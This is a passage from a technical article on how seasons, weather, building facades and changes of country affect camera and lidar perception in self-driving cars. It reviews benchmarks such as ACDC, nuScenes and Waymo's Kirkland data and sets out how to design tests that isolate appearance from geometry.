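mismatch = min over x of ‖q − Dx‖²

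The method picks the place with the smallest mismatch. An image from late October can match a blend of the summer and winter views, even if nobody mapped the route in October. The method raised Recall@1 by up to about 18% compared with a single-season map, without retraining.

Finding the right stretch of railway is much easier than keeping a car in its lane, which requires centimetre accuracy. An early test of precise camera localization, *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (2017), used a year of recordings from Oxford. The season hardly mattered. A method called Active Search placed 95.5% of images from overcast summer days within five metres and 10° of their true position and orientation, and 93.8% of those from overcast winter days. Direct sun cut the share to 69.1%, and night to 3.4%. The paper attributes the small effect of season to building facades,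 which fill most of the pictures and look the same in July and January.

The same benchmark also covers Pittsburgh, where the result was different. *FUSELOC* (2024) reports that a car with two cameras drove an 8.5 km route through the centre and suburbs 16 times in twelve months, and that the map was built from images taken on sunny days when the trees were bare. Active Search placed 52.5% of leafless images within 25 cm and 2° of their true position and orientation, but only 28.8% of images with leaves. Its success rate was 55.2% in urban areas, 20.7% in suburbs and 12.7% in parks, where patches of foliage look much alike.

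Two other results from Pittsburgh make the problem look more manageable. NetVLAD, which compares whole images instead of small details, located 82.0% of the leafless images and 80.1% of the leafy ones to within five metres. When a version of Active Search combined a sequence of images, it located 86.6% of the leafy ones to within 25 cm, compared with 77.6% of the leafless ones. That version was given near-perfect data on how the car moved between images, so its scores are an upper bound. But a real car also captures many frames, so testing one image at a time probably overstates the harm from leaves.

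More recent camera methods still struggle in the countryside. In *4Seasons*, Wenzel, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested them around Munich with a stricter error limit of 10 cm and 1°. The best method met this limit for 40.3% of images on average, 68.6% on a loop through an industrial area and 8.0% among farm fields. The gap isn't purely seasonal, because weather and time of day also varied between the drives and the fields have few distinctive objects in any month.

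Shadows, which harmed lane detectors in simulation, can help cameras track the car's movement from frame to frame. On the industrial loop, all the tracking methods that Wenzel and colleagues tested did better in sunshine than under cloud, probably because shadows gave the plain asphalt some texture. Shadows stay in place for the few seconds that tracking needs, but they change over the months between mapping and driving, so they could mislead a car that is comparing the road with its map.

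### Lidar on the same route through the year

Lidar localization in a city barely changes with the leaves. Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, mapped an 8 km route in Toronto on 26 November 2020, when the trees were bare. They then located the car on that map during ten later drives. Five of them show the range:

| Drive | Conditions | Sideways error | Error along the road |
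|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2020 | no leaves | 6.0 cm | 5.9 cm |
| 26 January 2021 | snowstorm | 2.3 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 9 March 2021 | no leaves | 2.1 cm | 2.8 cm |
| 29 June 2021 | full leaves, rain | 2.5 cm | 5.6 cm |
| 8 September 2021 | full leaves, night | 3.0 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Mean of all ten | | 3.1 cm | 3.9 cm |

The largest errors occurred on a drive only eight days after the mapping drive, when the trees were still bare. Sideways errors on the two leafy drives were below average. The June drive had a larger error along the road, but that was also the rainy drive. The reference positions are only accurate to about 2 to 4 cm, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

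The software's filtering helps explain the result. Before matching a scan to the map, it keeps only points that lie on fairly flat surfaces, such as walls and roads, and ignores points that fit the map badly. The flatness check removes most points from leaves. During the snowstorm, the same filtering removed nearly all the snowflakes, even though ice blocked about a quarter of the lidar's view.

Lisus and colleagues found that many localization methods performed significantly worse on harder roads, so a method with an error of 3 cm on one suburban route may be less accurate on a road through a forest.

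Boxan and colleagues tested cameras and lidar together in such a forest, on a robot that repeated six routes over a year. Over short stretches, the steadiest lidar method misjudged the distance travelled by a median of less than 0.6% in summer, autumn and winter. Two of the three camera methods became significantly less accurate after summer, and the third held steady until winter. When the robot had to locate itself on a map from another season, the lidar methods completed their runs, while the camera methods often failed because too few details matched. Some failed even within a single season because different stretches of the forest road look so similar.

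*FoMo*, an earlier evaluation of the same recordings, reports worse results for lidar. Using a map from January, when high snowbanks lined the road, one lidar method drifted by 4.0% of the distance travelled on an August drive and 46.5% on an October drive. Neither drive had snow, so the missing snowbanks alone can't account for the difference. The camera method had lower errors on most drives, including 0.9% on the October drive, but it lost part of the route on two drives and nearly all of it on a third, at night.

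These tests suggest that a season of leaf growth barely reduces a lidar's performance where there are buildings to match, and that the reduction for a camera depends heavily on how much of its view is greenery. The camera and lidar figures come from different cities and use different measures, so the two reductions can't be compared exactly. The figures also don't show how leaves affect pedestrian detection.

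### Glass, concrete and brick

Facades helped the cameras in Oxford because they stayed the same all year. In another city, however, the facades are different, and a survey of street panoramas can show by how much. Pick a few hundred points at random along the planned routes in both cities, and record the main material in each picture. If a share p of n pictures shows mostly glass, the margin of error is about

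± 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 20% of 300 pictures show a given building material, the margin of error (two standard errors) is 4.6 percentage points. Neighbouring pictures often show the same building, so the picture locations should be well spread out. Property records can also help, such as Boston's, which list the exterior finish of many houses.

Glass is the most troublesome material for a lidar. A clear pane reflects about 8% of a beam that hits it head-on and lets most of the rest through, so the lidar records objects behind the glass, which in a shop may include a mannequin shaped like a pedestrian. At shallow angles the pane acts as a mirror, reflecting about 15% of a beam that arrives 60° from head-on and 54% at 80°, the angle at which a car's forward beams meet facades farther down the street.

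When a lidar beam bounces off a window and hits a parked van, the echo returns by the same path. The lidar calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it places a phantom van behind the glass. If the beam strikes the window at 80° from head-on, the phantom's echo has about 29% of the strength it would have without the bounce, easily enough to register at short range, compared with 0.6% for a head-on beam. Many office windows also have a coating that reflects infrared, so two towers that look alike in a photograph can produce quite different scans.

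Dark stone and paint shorten the distance at which a lidar can detect a wall. This rarely matters on a narrow street, where the walls are close, but it can leave a scan with fewer of the distant points that help the car work out its position.

Cameras have more trouble with pale surfaces. Suppose facades fill 40% of the picture and everything else reflects 15% of the light on average. Replacing red brick that reflects 25% with concrete that reflects 45% raises the average from 19% to 27%, and automatic exposure drops by about 30%. A pedestrian in dark clothes comes out darker by the same proportion, which is a much smaller change than the fourfold cut in the earlier example of fresh snow.

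Brick and tile create a different problem because every piece looks like its neighbours. If the software matches a brick to the one beside it on the map, the car's estimated position is off by about 20 cm, twice the limit in the Munich test. Windows and doors usually help the software find the correct match. Lidar is mostly unaffected because it measures distance to within about 2 cm, and the grooves between bricks are shallower than that.

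### Facades that identify a city

Facades and street fixtures can help distinguish one city from another. In *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?*, Doersch, Singh and colleagues (2012) used software to search Google Street View images from twelve cities for small details that were common in Paris and rare elsewhere. The software found balconies with iron railings, street signs and lamp posts, and did not need famous landmarks. Eleven volunteers also judged whether random street scenes came from Paris and were right 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

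The software found fewer distinctive details in American cities, and many of those were cars or parts of the road. Facades may therefore differ less between two American cities than between either city and Paris.

A facade can be distinctive to a city without confusing a driving system. Abou Haidar and colleagues' best lidar network, for example, still recognised buildings well in Paris. In lidar data, a Parisian wall looks much like any other wall. A camera also records the railings and the colour of the stone, so a camera network's accuracy could drop more.

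The tests above can't measure the size of that loss, because none of them changes the facades while keeping the road, traffic and light the same. Tests that repeat a route keep the same buildings, and comparisons between cities change all of these at once. The loss is rarely a concern for localization, since a car in a new city uses a map of that city, which already includes its facades. It matters for detection, because a network trained in one city has to pick out pedestrians against the walls of another.

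## Designing a test that isolates appearance

A test isolates appearance when the look of a scene changes while its roads, objects, sensors and labels stay the same. Two ordinary datasets from different cities never meet that standard, but a test can come much closer to it than most published ones do. The procedure has six steps:

1. Tabulate the light, weather and season of the images in both datasets.
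2. Keep the sensors, their mounting and the labelling rules the same.
3. Pair each image with one of the same place in the other condition.
4. Choose the score against which to measure the loss.
5. Change one factor at a time, then test combinations.
6. Report the results for each class of object, with their uncertainty.

### Tabulating light, weather and season

The first step can expose a flawed comparison before anyone trains a network. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a free tool for finding lopsided patterns in image datasets and applies it to BDD100K, a collection of videos uploaded by American drivers. The tag "snowy" appears on 10% of the images from New York City but 0.3% of those from Northern California.

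Comparing all the snowy images in BDD100K with all the others would partly measure the difference between New York and California, not just the effect of snow. Even if the two regions supplied equal numbers of images, 97% of the snowy ones would come from New York, compared with 47% of the rest.

Images can be unevenly distributed in ways that weather tags don't show. Wang and colleagues also found that the wealthiest parts of New York had far more images per square mile, and that images from wealthier areas were more likely to show bicycles and pedestrians. The table should therefore include the type of road and the number of objects per image.

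The same formulas and public records as before give the solar elevation, visibility, snow and greenness for each recording's time and place. A tester can sort each of these variables into a few bands, such as sun below the horizon, from the horizon to 25°, and above 25°, then count each dataset's images in every combination of bands. Only combinations that occur in both datasets allow a direct comparison. For example, if every snowy image came from New York, no statistical correction could show how snow affects a network's score in California.

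### The same sensors, labels and places

*ACDC* comes closer to a controlled test than most camera datasets. It pairs each of its 4,006 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with an image from another drive along the same Swiss route in clear daylight, matched by GPS. The dataset includes labels for 1,503 of the clear-daylight images.

Even so, the camera was outside the windscreen on the clear and night drives but inside it on the drives in fog, rain and snow. Glass adds reflections and collects raindrops, so a clear image and the foggy image paired with it differ in more than fog. The night pairs don't have this problem because both images were taken from outside.

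Differences in labelling rules can also be mistaken for an effect of the weather. An annotator who sees only a foggy image leaves out whatever the fog hides, so the network is not penalized for missing it. ACDC's annotators also consulted a matching clear-weather image and labelled hidden parts of the scene, which makes the test stricter. Comparing results on a dataset labelled this way with results on one labelled from single images would exaggerate the harm from fog.

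Pairing images by place keeps the roads and buildings the same, but the cars and pedestrians change between drives. In *WeatherProof*, Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore don't count ACDC's images as true pairs. They assembled 174,000 images from clips in which the scene barely changes between bad and clear weather, so the same labels fit both.

That nearly isolates the weather, but only for the background, because the ten classes include trees, buildings and sky but no vehicles or people. Roads are a class, but the best network scored only 5 on them, so we can learn little about driving from the dataset.

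### Three measures of the loss

The relative drop from source region to target region measures how much worse a network does after the move. Weather, country, camera and traffic all change together, so an operator can't work out the cause from the drop alone.

The domain gap shows how much lost performance a model could recover by training on target data. But if fog completely hides a pedestrian, the source-only model and the oracle both miss the pedestrian, so the gap is zero even though the danger is real.

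A third measure, the same-place loss, is a network's score on clear images of a place minus its score on adverse images of that place. It includes errors caused by adverse conditions hiding a pedestrian, but excludes the effect of changing country. It can't show whether more training would help, and differences in traffic between the two sets of images can still distort it.

*ACDC* provides the scores for the first two measures. They come from DeepLabv2, an older segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, which contains mostly German streets in good weather. DeepLabv2 has an mIoU of 65.1 on Cityscapes. The table gives its scores on ACDC and those of oracles trained on each condition.

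| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 33.5 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Oracle | 52.2 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 45.4 |
| Relative drop from Cityscapes | 49% | 32% | 38% | 54% |
| Domain gap, in points | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Performance has the largest relative drop at night, but fog has the largest domain gap. Even the oracle did badly at night, so extra training images recovered less performance there. An operator deciding when to keep cars off the road would worry most about night, while a team choosing which images to label would start with fog.

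Neither measure isolates the effect of weather here, because Cityscapes also has different streets and a different camera. Another experiment in *ACDC* suggests how much those differences matter. DeepLabv3+, a later version of the network, scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes and 59.2 after training on ACDC's night images. Training on ACDC's foggy images instead raised the night score to 40.7, and training on its rainy images raised it to 46.0.

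Training on images without any darkness closed between 46% and 61% of the "night" gap. Both these and the night images were taken on Swiss roads with the same camera model, which probably explains part of the gain. Training on poor visibility of any kind may also explain some of it.

### Five detectors moved from America to Switzerland

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested the detectors on other clear BDD100K images and then on adverse-condition images from ACDC. They measured mAP over cars, buses, trucks and people, counting a detection if its box overlapped the true box by at least half.

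The relative drops were 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow and 50 to 63% at night. For example, the detector YOLO11m scored 68.18 in clear weather and 31.65 at night:

(68.18 − 31.65) / 68.18 = 53.6%

The arithmetic is right, but it's risky to read the result as the effect of darkness. The 63% at the top of the range also comes from a detector called DETR that scored only 28 in clear weather, when the other four scored between 56 and 68. Without it, the night range is 50 to 58%. (The rain results need an explanation before anyone relies on them, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images and ACDC has only 1,000.)

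The problem is clearest in the fog results. Mahin and colleagues' formula counts any improvement as a drop of zero, which hides that three of the five detectors did better in fog than in clear weather. One of them, Faster R-CNN, improved by 7% overall and by 27% on trucks. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to detect, so something besides the fog must have changed.

The clear and foggy images differed in more than weather. The clear reference images came from American drivers' dashcams, and the foggy ones came from a research car in Switzerland. Traffic differed even between conditions within ACDC, whose fog test had 401 trucks in 490 images while its night test had 22 in 487. So even if the measured loss from fog was zero, fog could have caused a real loss that easier scenes cancelled out.

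Rare classes cause a second problem, because mAP gives every class the same weight. The table splits YOLO11m's night loss by class.

| Class | Objects in the night test | Clear score | Night score | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 83.1 | 65.2 | 12% |
| Person | 829 | 63.9 | 41.8 | 15% |
| Bus | 57 | 62.3 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Truck | 22 | 63.4 | 5.7 | 39% |

Buses and trucks make up less than 3% of the objects but account for 73% of the loss. For cars and people alone, the drop is 27% instead of 54% at night, and 4% instead of 24% in snow.

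A loss measured on only a few vehicles may be real, but its size is uncertain. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks at night. If the trucks were a random sample, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 43%. In fog it found 19 of the 23 buses, and one bus more or less would change that rate by four percentage points. Large vehicles may well be much harder to detect at night, but this test included too few of them to estimate how much harder.

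### What ACDC's clear images can repair

Testing the five detectors on ACDC's own clear images would remove the change of country from the comparison, but Mahin and colleagues didn't do this. The closest published result is in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025), which used those images for both training and testing.

| Task and training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
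|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, clear only | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Segmentation, all conditions | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |
| Detection, all conditions | 32.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |

The segmentation network, REIN, was first trained on Cityscapes. With only clear ACDC images added to its training, it lost 20.8 points at night, a relative drop of 26%. Training on all conditions recovered just 4.3 of those points. In snow it lost 1.6 points, and in fog it did better than in clear weather.

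These domain gaps, between 2 and 6 points, are far smaller than DeepLabv2's because REIN is a much stronger network. It scored 77.6 on ACDC's adverse test images without training on any ACDC images, compared with 38.0 for DeepLabv2. Weather losses measured on networks from 2021 or earlier therefore don't reliably predict the losses of current networks.

The detector scored 53.0 in fog and only 32.3 in clear weather. Shapiro and colleagues found that the clear images contain more small objects and more objects from classes that are hard to detect, so the gap does not show that fog helps detection.

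Their training experiments support the same conclusion. A detector trained on clear and foggy images scored 44.6 in fog. Replacing the foggy images with snowy ones raised the fog score to 51.4, and replacing them with night images raised it to 46.2. If the look of fog were the main difficulty, foggy images should have helped most. Perhaps the other sets contained more useful examples of the objects in the fog test.

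ACDC's clear images therefore fix only part of the comparison. The published scores also pool the clear images paired with all four conditions, so the fog score isn't compared with clear images of the same roads. A better analysis would compare each condition with its own clear images and report results for fixed objects, such as roads and signs, separately from those for traffic. For cars and people, it would compare objects of similar size.

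The night result is the most trustworthy of the four. The camera was outside the windscreen on both drives, and according to Shapiro and colleagues, the clear and night images both contain many difficult objects. The loss of about a quarter is a more believable estimate of the effect of darkness on this network than the 54% for DeepLabv2, which included a change of country. It still can't replace the detector figures, because segmentation is a different task from detection.

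### One factor, then combinations

Editing photographs changes their appearance without changing the traffic in them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, took 7,481 labelled images from the German dataset KITTI and added fog, low light, rain, falling snow or lying snow. Each factor had nine levels, from none to severe. Every vehicle stays where it was, so the original labels still apply.

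They ran three ready-made vehicle detectors on the edited images and scored them with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed vehicles. A detector passed a setting if its F1 was at least 0.65, a level that all three reached on the unedited images.

| Factors changed | Combinations of detector and factors | Combinations with a failure at some level |
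|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 5 |
| Two | 27 | 19 |
| Three | 21 | 19 |

Two-thirds of the single-factor tests found no failure even at the most severe level, but nearly all the three-factor tests found one. Part of this increase is automatic, because a detector that fails in heavy fog also fails a three-factor test whose combinations include heavy fog alone. But milder effects can also combine to cause a failure. Gella and colleagues found that losses in real images were typically larger when rain or snow came with fog. The size of a combined loss is hard to predict from the separate losses. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) found that the losses from separate shifts in a driving simulator did not simply add up.

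The weak point also depends on the detector. YOLO11s had the best score on the unedited images, but in the darkest setting, with fog corresponding to a meteorological optical range of about 100 metres, it scored 0.643 and failed. The other two detectors scored 0.663 and 0.667 and passed. When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict where a second would fail, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used the second detector's own results. A company therefore has to test the system it intends to deploy.

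Testing every combination of three factors at nine levels each takes 729 runs per detector, but software can reduce that number by choosing the most useful runs. Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested settings and how uncertain each estimate is. The software then picks the run likely to classify the most settings as passing or failing, updates the model and repeats. On average, it needed about 69 runs to locate the boundary between passing and failing accurately enough.

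The boundary differs between scenes, even on the same route. For a new view, predictions based on similar-looking images were right for 78% of weather settings. Four test runs on the new view raised that to 82%. The predictions are accurate enough to help choose what to test next, but they are wrong far too often to replace the test.

Edited images can also misrepresent real conditions. A darkened daytime photograph lacks the light that headlights and street lamps cast at night, and Mohamed and Huang's fog looked realistic but was a poor substitute for real fog in training. A sensible compromise is to use edited images to find the settings where a detector starts to fail, then record real images in a few of those settings.

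### Uncertainty by class

The number of labelled objects usually overstates how much evidence a test contains. If the test car follows one bus for ten labelled frames, the table counts ten buses, but the detector has faced only one. The margin of error should therefore come from whole drives instead of single objects:

1. Draw drives at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
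2. Keep every adverse drive together with its clear partner, so that differences between places largely cancel out.
3. Recalculate the loss for each class.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The range will be unreliable with only three or four drives per condition. The remedy is to record more drives, because labelling more frames from the same ones barely helps.

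The same network can score differently when it is trained again. Shapiro and colleagues repeated each segmentation experiment ten times. Mahin and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the small differences they found between detectors may be partly due to chance.

A rough calculation before recording shows which classes a test can cover. Measuring a success rate near 23%, like the one for trucks at night, to within five percentage points takes about 280 separate trucks. At 22 trucks per 487 images, that requires at least 6,200 night images. Sending the car to a freight depot after dark would be less work, as long as it also records the same depot by day.

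## Comparing appearance with geometry and sensors in perception tests

When light, plants, cars and roads all change at once between two regions, comparing how much performance a camera network and a lidar network each lose can help separate the causes. Darkness degrades a camera's image but barely changes a lidar's points, whereas an unfamiliar truck body changes the input of both.

In a 2021 study, Jaritz and colleagues made this comparison for several moves. Networks have improved a great deal since then, so the ranking of the losses is now more informative than their size.

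### Two networks label the same points

The camera network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture in steps to recognise what it contains, then enlarges it again to label each pixel. The lidar network divides space into five-centimetre cubes and processes only those that contain a point. To compare the networks on the same points, Jaritz and colleagues find the pixel each lidar point falls on and use the camera network's label for that pixel.

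The lidar network receives the position of each point but not its intensity, so paint and surface material can affect it only by making an echo disappear.

| Move | Camera: source-only | Camera: oracle | Camera: gap | Lidar: source-only | Lidar: oracle | Lidar: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night (nuScenes) | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.6 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 1.1 |
| USA to Singapore (nuScenes) | 58.4 | 75.4 | 17.0 | 62.8 | 76.0 | 13.3 |
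| A2D2 to SemanticKITTI | 34.2 | 59.3 | 25.1 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 36.0 |

All figures are mIoU points. The nuScenes tests leave out pedestrians and use six classes: vehicles, roads, sidewalks, vegetation, other ground such as grass, and man-made structures. The test in the last row uses ten classes, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.

That last row has the largest losses, but climate can hardly be the reason, since both datasets come from southern Germany. The datasets also differ in equipment and labelling. A2D2 used three 16-beam lidars, two of them tilted, while SemanticKITTI used a single 64-beam lidar. A2D2's annotators labelled the camera images, and each lidar point took the label of the pixel it fell on. SemanticKITTI's annotators labelled the points directly.

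A side experiment in the paper suggests that the number of beams is not the cause. Jaritz and colleagues trained the lidar network on 64-beam scans from SemanticKITTI and tested it on nuScenes, whose lidar has 32 beams. The network scored 54.9 when trained on the full scans and 53.1 when the training scans were thinned to 32 beams.

The camera network scored 47.6 on the same move. There was no oracle, but if one would score about 75, as both oracles did in Singapore, the camera network lost about 28 points and the lidar network about 20. In the table, the lidar lost more. Scores clearly fall a lot on a new dataset, but the lidar's don't always fall further than the camera's.

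### What the small loss at night implies

The first two rows of the table support an argument about what goes wrong in Singapore:

1. Darkness cost the lidar network 1.1 points, although it takes away nearly all the daylight.
2. Daylight in Boston and in Singapore differs far less than day and night do, so light should cost the lidar network no more than about a point in Singapore.
3. The cars carried the same sensors in both cities, and the same labelling rules applied.
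4. The other 12 points must therefore come from where the lidar points lie: the shapes of vehicles and buildings, the road layout, the plants, or how densely the points cover things.

*xMUDA* gives the example of couriers in Singapore, who often ride motorcycles with a large box behind the seat. This is unusual in the USA, and the box can make the motorcycle look more like a car in lidar data. A camera also records colour and texture, which can help tell the two apart.

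The argument separates light from everything else, but it doesn't separate appearance from geometry. Plants count as an appearance shift, yet lidar records their shapes. The Singapore bush that two models mistook for a vehicle would add to the same 12 points as an unfamiliar truck, and the two can't be distinguished from these scores.

Subtracting the lidar network's 13.3-point drop from the camera network's 17.0-point drop isolates the effect of light and colour only if new shapes lower both networks' scores equally. But a camera network that can rely on colour may lose less from an unfamiliar truck body than the lidar network does, in which case light and colour account for more than the remaining 3.7 points.

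### Most night scenes are in Singapore

The night recordings in nuScenes come mostly from Singapore, so the day-to-night test is partly a test of changing country, and vice versa. *DualCross* (2023) counts 467 scenes from Boston and 383 from Singapore, with 99 of the 850 recorded at night. *PreSight* (2024), which sorts the scenes by district, places at least 66 of those 99 in Singapore.

This barely weakens the argument about lidar. About 300 of the daytime scenes also come from Singapore, so the daytime network's training data included streets there. Any remaining effect of the country would have widened the night gap, which was tiny anyway.

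The camera's 17-point gap in Singapore needs correcting because some of it comes from night scenes rather than the country. The night test has 602 frames. If between two-thirds and all of them come from Singapore, they make up 14 to 21% of the 2,929 frames in the Singapore test. At a loss of 13.6 points each, they would account for roughly 2 or 3 of the 17 points, though this is approximate because mIoU isn't a simple average over frames.

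The small size of the night set is a bigger concern. At two frames a second, its 602 frames cover about five minutes of driving, or 15 clips of 20 seconds. The training data also had only 2,779 night frames, against 24,745 by day. With more night training frames, the oracle might have scored higher and the lidar's gap might have been wider.

Still, the reverse experiment suggests the same thing. When trained only at night and tested by day, a lidar network scored 70.3 and the camera network scored 55.1.

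### Objects instead of surfaces

The choice of classes matters much more. Only one of the six classes in the table consists of movable objects. The earlier paper, *xMUDA*, used the same two networks and the same recordings but different classes: vehicles, pedestrians, bikes (including motorcycles), traffic cones and barriers, and one background class for everything else.

| Move | Classes | Camera gap | Lidar gap |
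|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | mostly surfaces | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| Day to night | mostly objects | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| USA to Singapore | mostly surfaces | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| USA to Singapore | mostly objects | 13.0 | 17.3 |

For objects, the lidar's advantage at night nearly disappears, and in Singapore the lidar's performance drops more than the camera's. A change of country looks like mainly a camera problem in the later paper and mainly a lidar problem in the earlier one, so quoting only one of them would be misleading.

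The two versions also labeled points differently. The earlier one gave every point inside an object's box that object's label, and the later one used labels made point by point. This seems to matter little. *Fusion-then-Distillation* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of label on nearly the same object classes. With the two kinds, the source-only lidar network scored 41.4 and 43.8 at night, and 46.8 and 48.0 in Singapore.

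The lidar's 5.9-point loss on objects in the dark is surprising, because lidar emits its own light. Chance may play a part, since the night set contains few objects. The oracle had also trained on night-time traffic, most of it in Singapore, so it may have learned features of the local vehicles rather than anything about darkness.

Caesar and colleagues found an even larger loss with object detectors. In relative terms, their lidar detector's score fell by 36% at night, and those of two camera detectors fell by 55% and 58%. These drops aren't domain gaps, because all three detectors had trained on both day and night data. They also point out that night scenes have very few objects and are harder to label. A harder test could explain much of the lidar detector's drop.

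The argument about Singapore holds even if the 5.9 points are taken at face value. Subtracting them for light leaves 11.4 of the lidar's 17.3 points for objects. With the other class list, 12.2 of 13.3 points remain. Either way, most of the lidar's loss must have causes other than light.

### From sunnier cities to rainy Kirkland

Comparing data from different cities in one country can show the effect of weather, because the cars and road rules stay much the same. Waymo recorded its main dataset in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, almost entirely in dry weather, and a smaller one in Kirkland, near Seattle, almost entirely in rain.

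Jaritz and colleagues found gaps of only 3.2 points for the camera and 5.5 for the lidar on this move, but they used a different reference, a network trained on the three source cities plus labelled frames from Kirkland. With the same kind of reference, the gaps from the USA to Singapore were 13.5 points for the camera and 9.9 for the lidar.

The change of reference was sensible because an ordinary oracle, trained only on labelled Kirkland frames, would have produced a negative gap. Kirkland had only 11,853 labelled frames, compared with 158,081 training frames from the source cities, and a camera network trained on the Kirkland frames alone scored 56.5 there, below the source-only network's 61.4. The Kirkland test also has just four classes (vehicles, pedestrians, signs and everything else), so it's only a rough guide to how the two moves compare.

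Rain reduced the lidar's performance more than the camera's here, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show a likely reason in *SPG*. They trained a lidar vehicle detector on the source cities and tested it on three sets of scans.

| Test scans | Missing points per scan | Points per vehicle | Vehicle AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source cities | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
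| Kirkland, rain | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

A full lidar scan has up to 163,800 points. Rain nearly doubled the number of missing points, presumably because a film of water reflects more of the beam away from the sensor. Vehicles were about the same size in both places. The change of city lowered the perception score by half a point, while rain lowered it by 21 points.

By design, this comparison separates weather from place more cleanly than most published comparisons, because it changes neither the country nor the company that recorded the data, unlike the 2026 study of detectors moved from America to Switzerland. But its dry-weather result is based on very little data. About 98% of Kirkland's 19,730 frames are rainy, which leaves around 400 dry frames, or two 20-second clips of nearly 200 frames each. If those two clips happen to be easy, they could hide a real difference between the cities.

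The 21-point loss is also a raw loss, not a domain gap. A vehicle with fewer points on it is harder for any network to detect, even one trained in the rain, as the Canadian tests showed for snow. This and the stricter demands of detection may explain why the loss is so much larger than the 5.5-point gap.

Xu and colleagues built a network that restores missing points. During training it hides a quarter of the occupied cells in each scan and learns to predict which cells belong to an object and where their points should lie. In use it adds up to 8,000 points to each scan, which raised vehicle AP in rainy Kirkland from 34.7 to 41.6. Deleting 17% of the training points at random, to match the number lost in rain, raised it only to 35.5, so the pattern of the missing points matters as well as their number.

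The method also helped in the dry source cities, where AP rose from 57.3 to 62.4. The gap between those cities and Kirkland narrowed only from 22.6 points to 20.9, so the method seems to improve detection in any weather more than it corrects for rain. Pedestrians remained the bigger problem. The original detector scored 55.2 on them in the source cities and 20.7 in Kirkland, and the method raised the Kirkland score to 23.7.

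### German cars and American cars

The clearest case of a geometric shift comes from car size, not climate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, moved lidar car detectors between five datasets and found that differences in car size caused most of the loss in accuracy. The best-selling vehicle in the USA was a Ford pickup more than five metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, which is about four metres long.

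A lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the car's full extent based on the cars in its training data. A detector trained in Germany therefore draws boxes sized for German cars around American ones, and many of those boxes count as misses under the 70% overlap rule.

Wang and colleagues lowered the amount by which a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. On the German dataset KITTI, once the required overlap fell below 40%, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. This confirmed that they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

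Their correction needs only the average length, width and height of cars in each region, which sales or registration records can supply:

Δ = average size in the target region − average size in the source region

They add Δ to the size of every labelled box in the source data, stretch the lidar points inside to fit, and train the detector a little longer on the result. The table shows results for a detector moved from KITTI to Waymo's data, for cars up to 70 metres away that are at most partly hidden.

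| Treatment | AP on Waymo |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI, no correction | 12.3 |
| Δ added to the predicted boxes, no further training | 13.1 |
| Further training on resized German cars | 49.4 |
| Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 55.3 |
| True size given to each detected car | 63.0 |
| Trained on Waymo (oracle) | 67.9 |

Resizing the cars recovered 37 of the 56 points in the domain gap, without any labels from the USA. Climate, the change of lidar and all other differences together account for at most the remaining third. KITTI contains only clear days, while the Waymo data include night and some rain. Adding Δ to the predicted boxes hardly helped, because the detector already enlarges its boxes slightly for larger cars, so the addition makes them too large.

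The row with true sizes suggests that size explains even more, but it overstates how well the method does against the oracle. The oracle wasn't given the true size of every car, and its score would also have risen if it had been.

Much of this loss would probably disappear under the nuScenes rule, which checks only the centre of a box. Segmentation draws no boxes, so this kind of error can't explain the 13 points that the lidar network lost in Singapore. Whether the error matters on the road depends on the manoeuvre. A car following a pickup needs the position of the pickup's rear bumper, which the lidar measures directly, but a car pulling in ahead needs the position of the pickup's front.

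The sensor also limits how well a detector can score. A detector moved from KITTI to nuScenes, which has sparser lidar, scored 8.3, and using true object sizes raised that only to 18.2. Even a detector trained on nuScenes itself scored only 21.2. That detector scored higher on Waymo's data, at 30.8, so its relative drop from source to target would be negative, even though it scored 37 points below a detector trained on Waymo.

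### Recovering the loss without local labels

Adding labelled data from the new country is the most reliable way to recover accuracy, and it doesn't take much. In a second experiment, Jaritz and colleagues added 2,884 labelled frames from Singapore, about 24 minutes of driving, to the American training data. The camera network gained 13.5 points and the lidar network gained 9.9. This fits Caesar and colleagues' finding that detectors trained on data from both countries scored only slightly lower in Singapore than overall.

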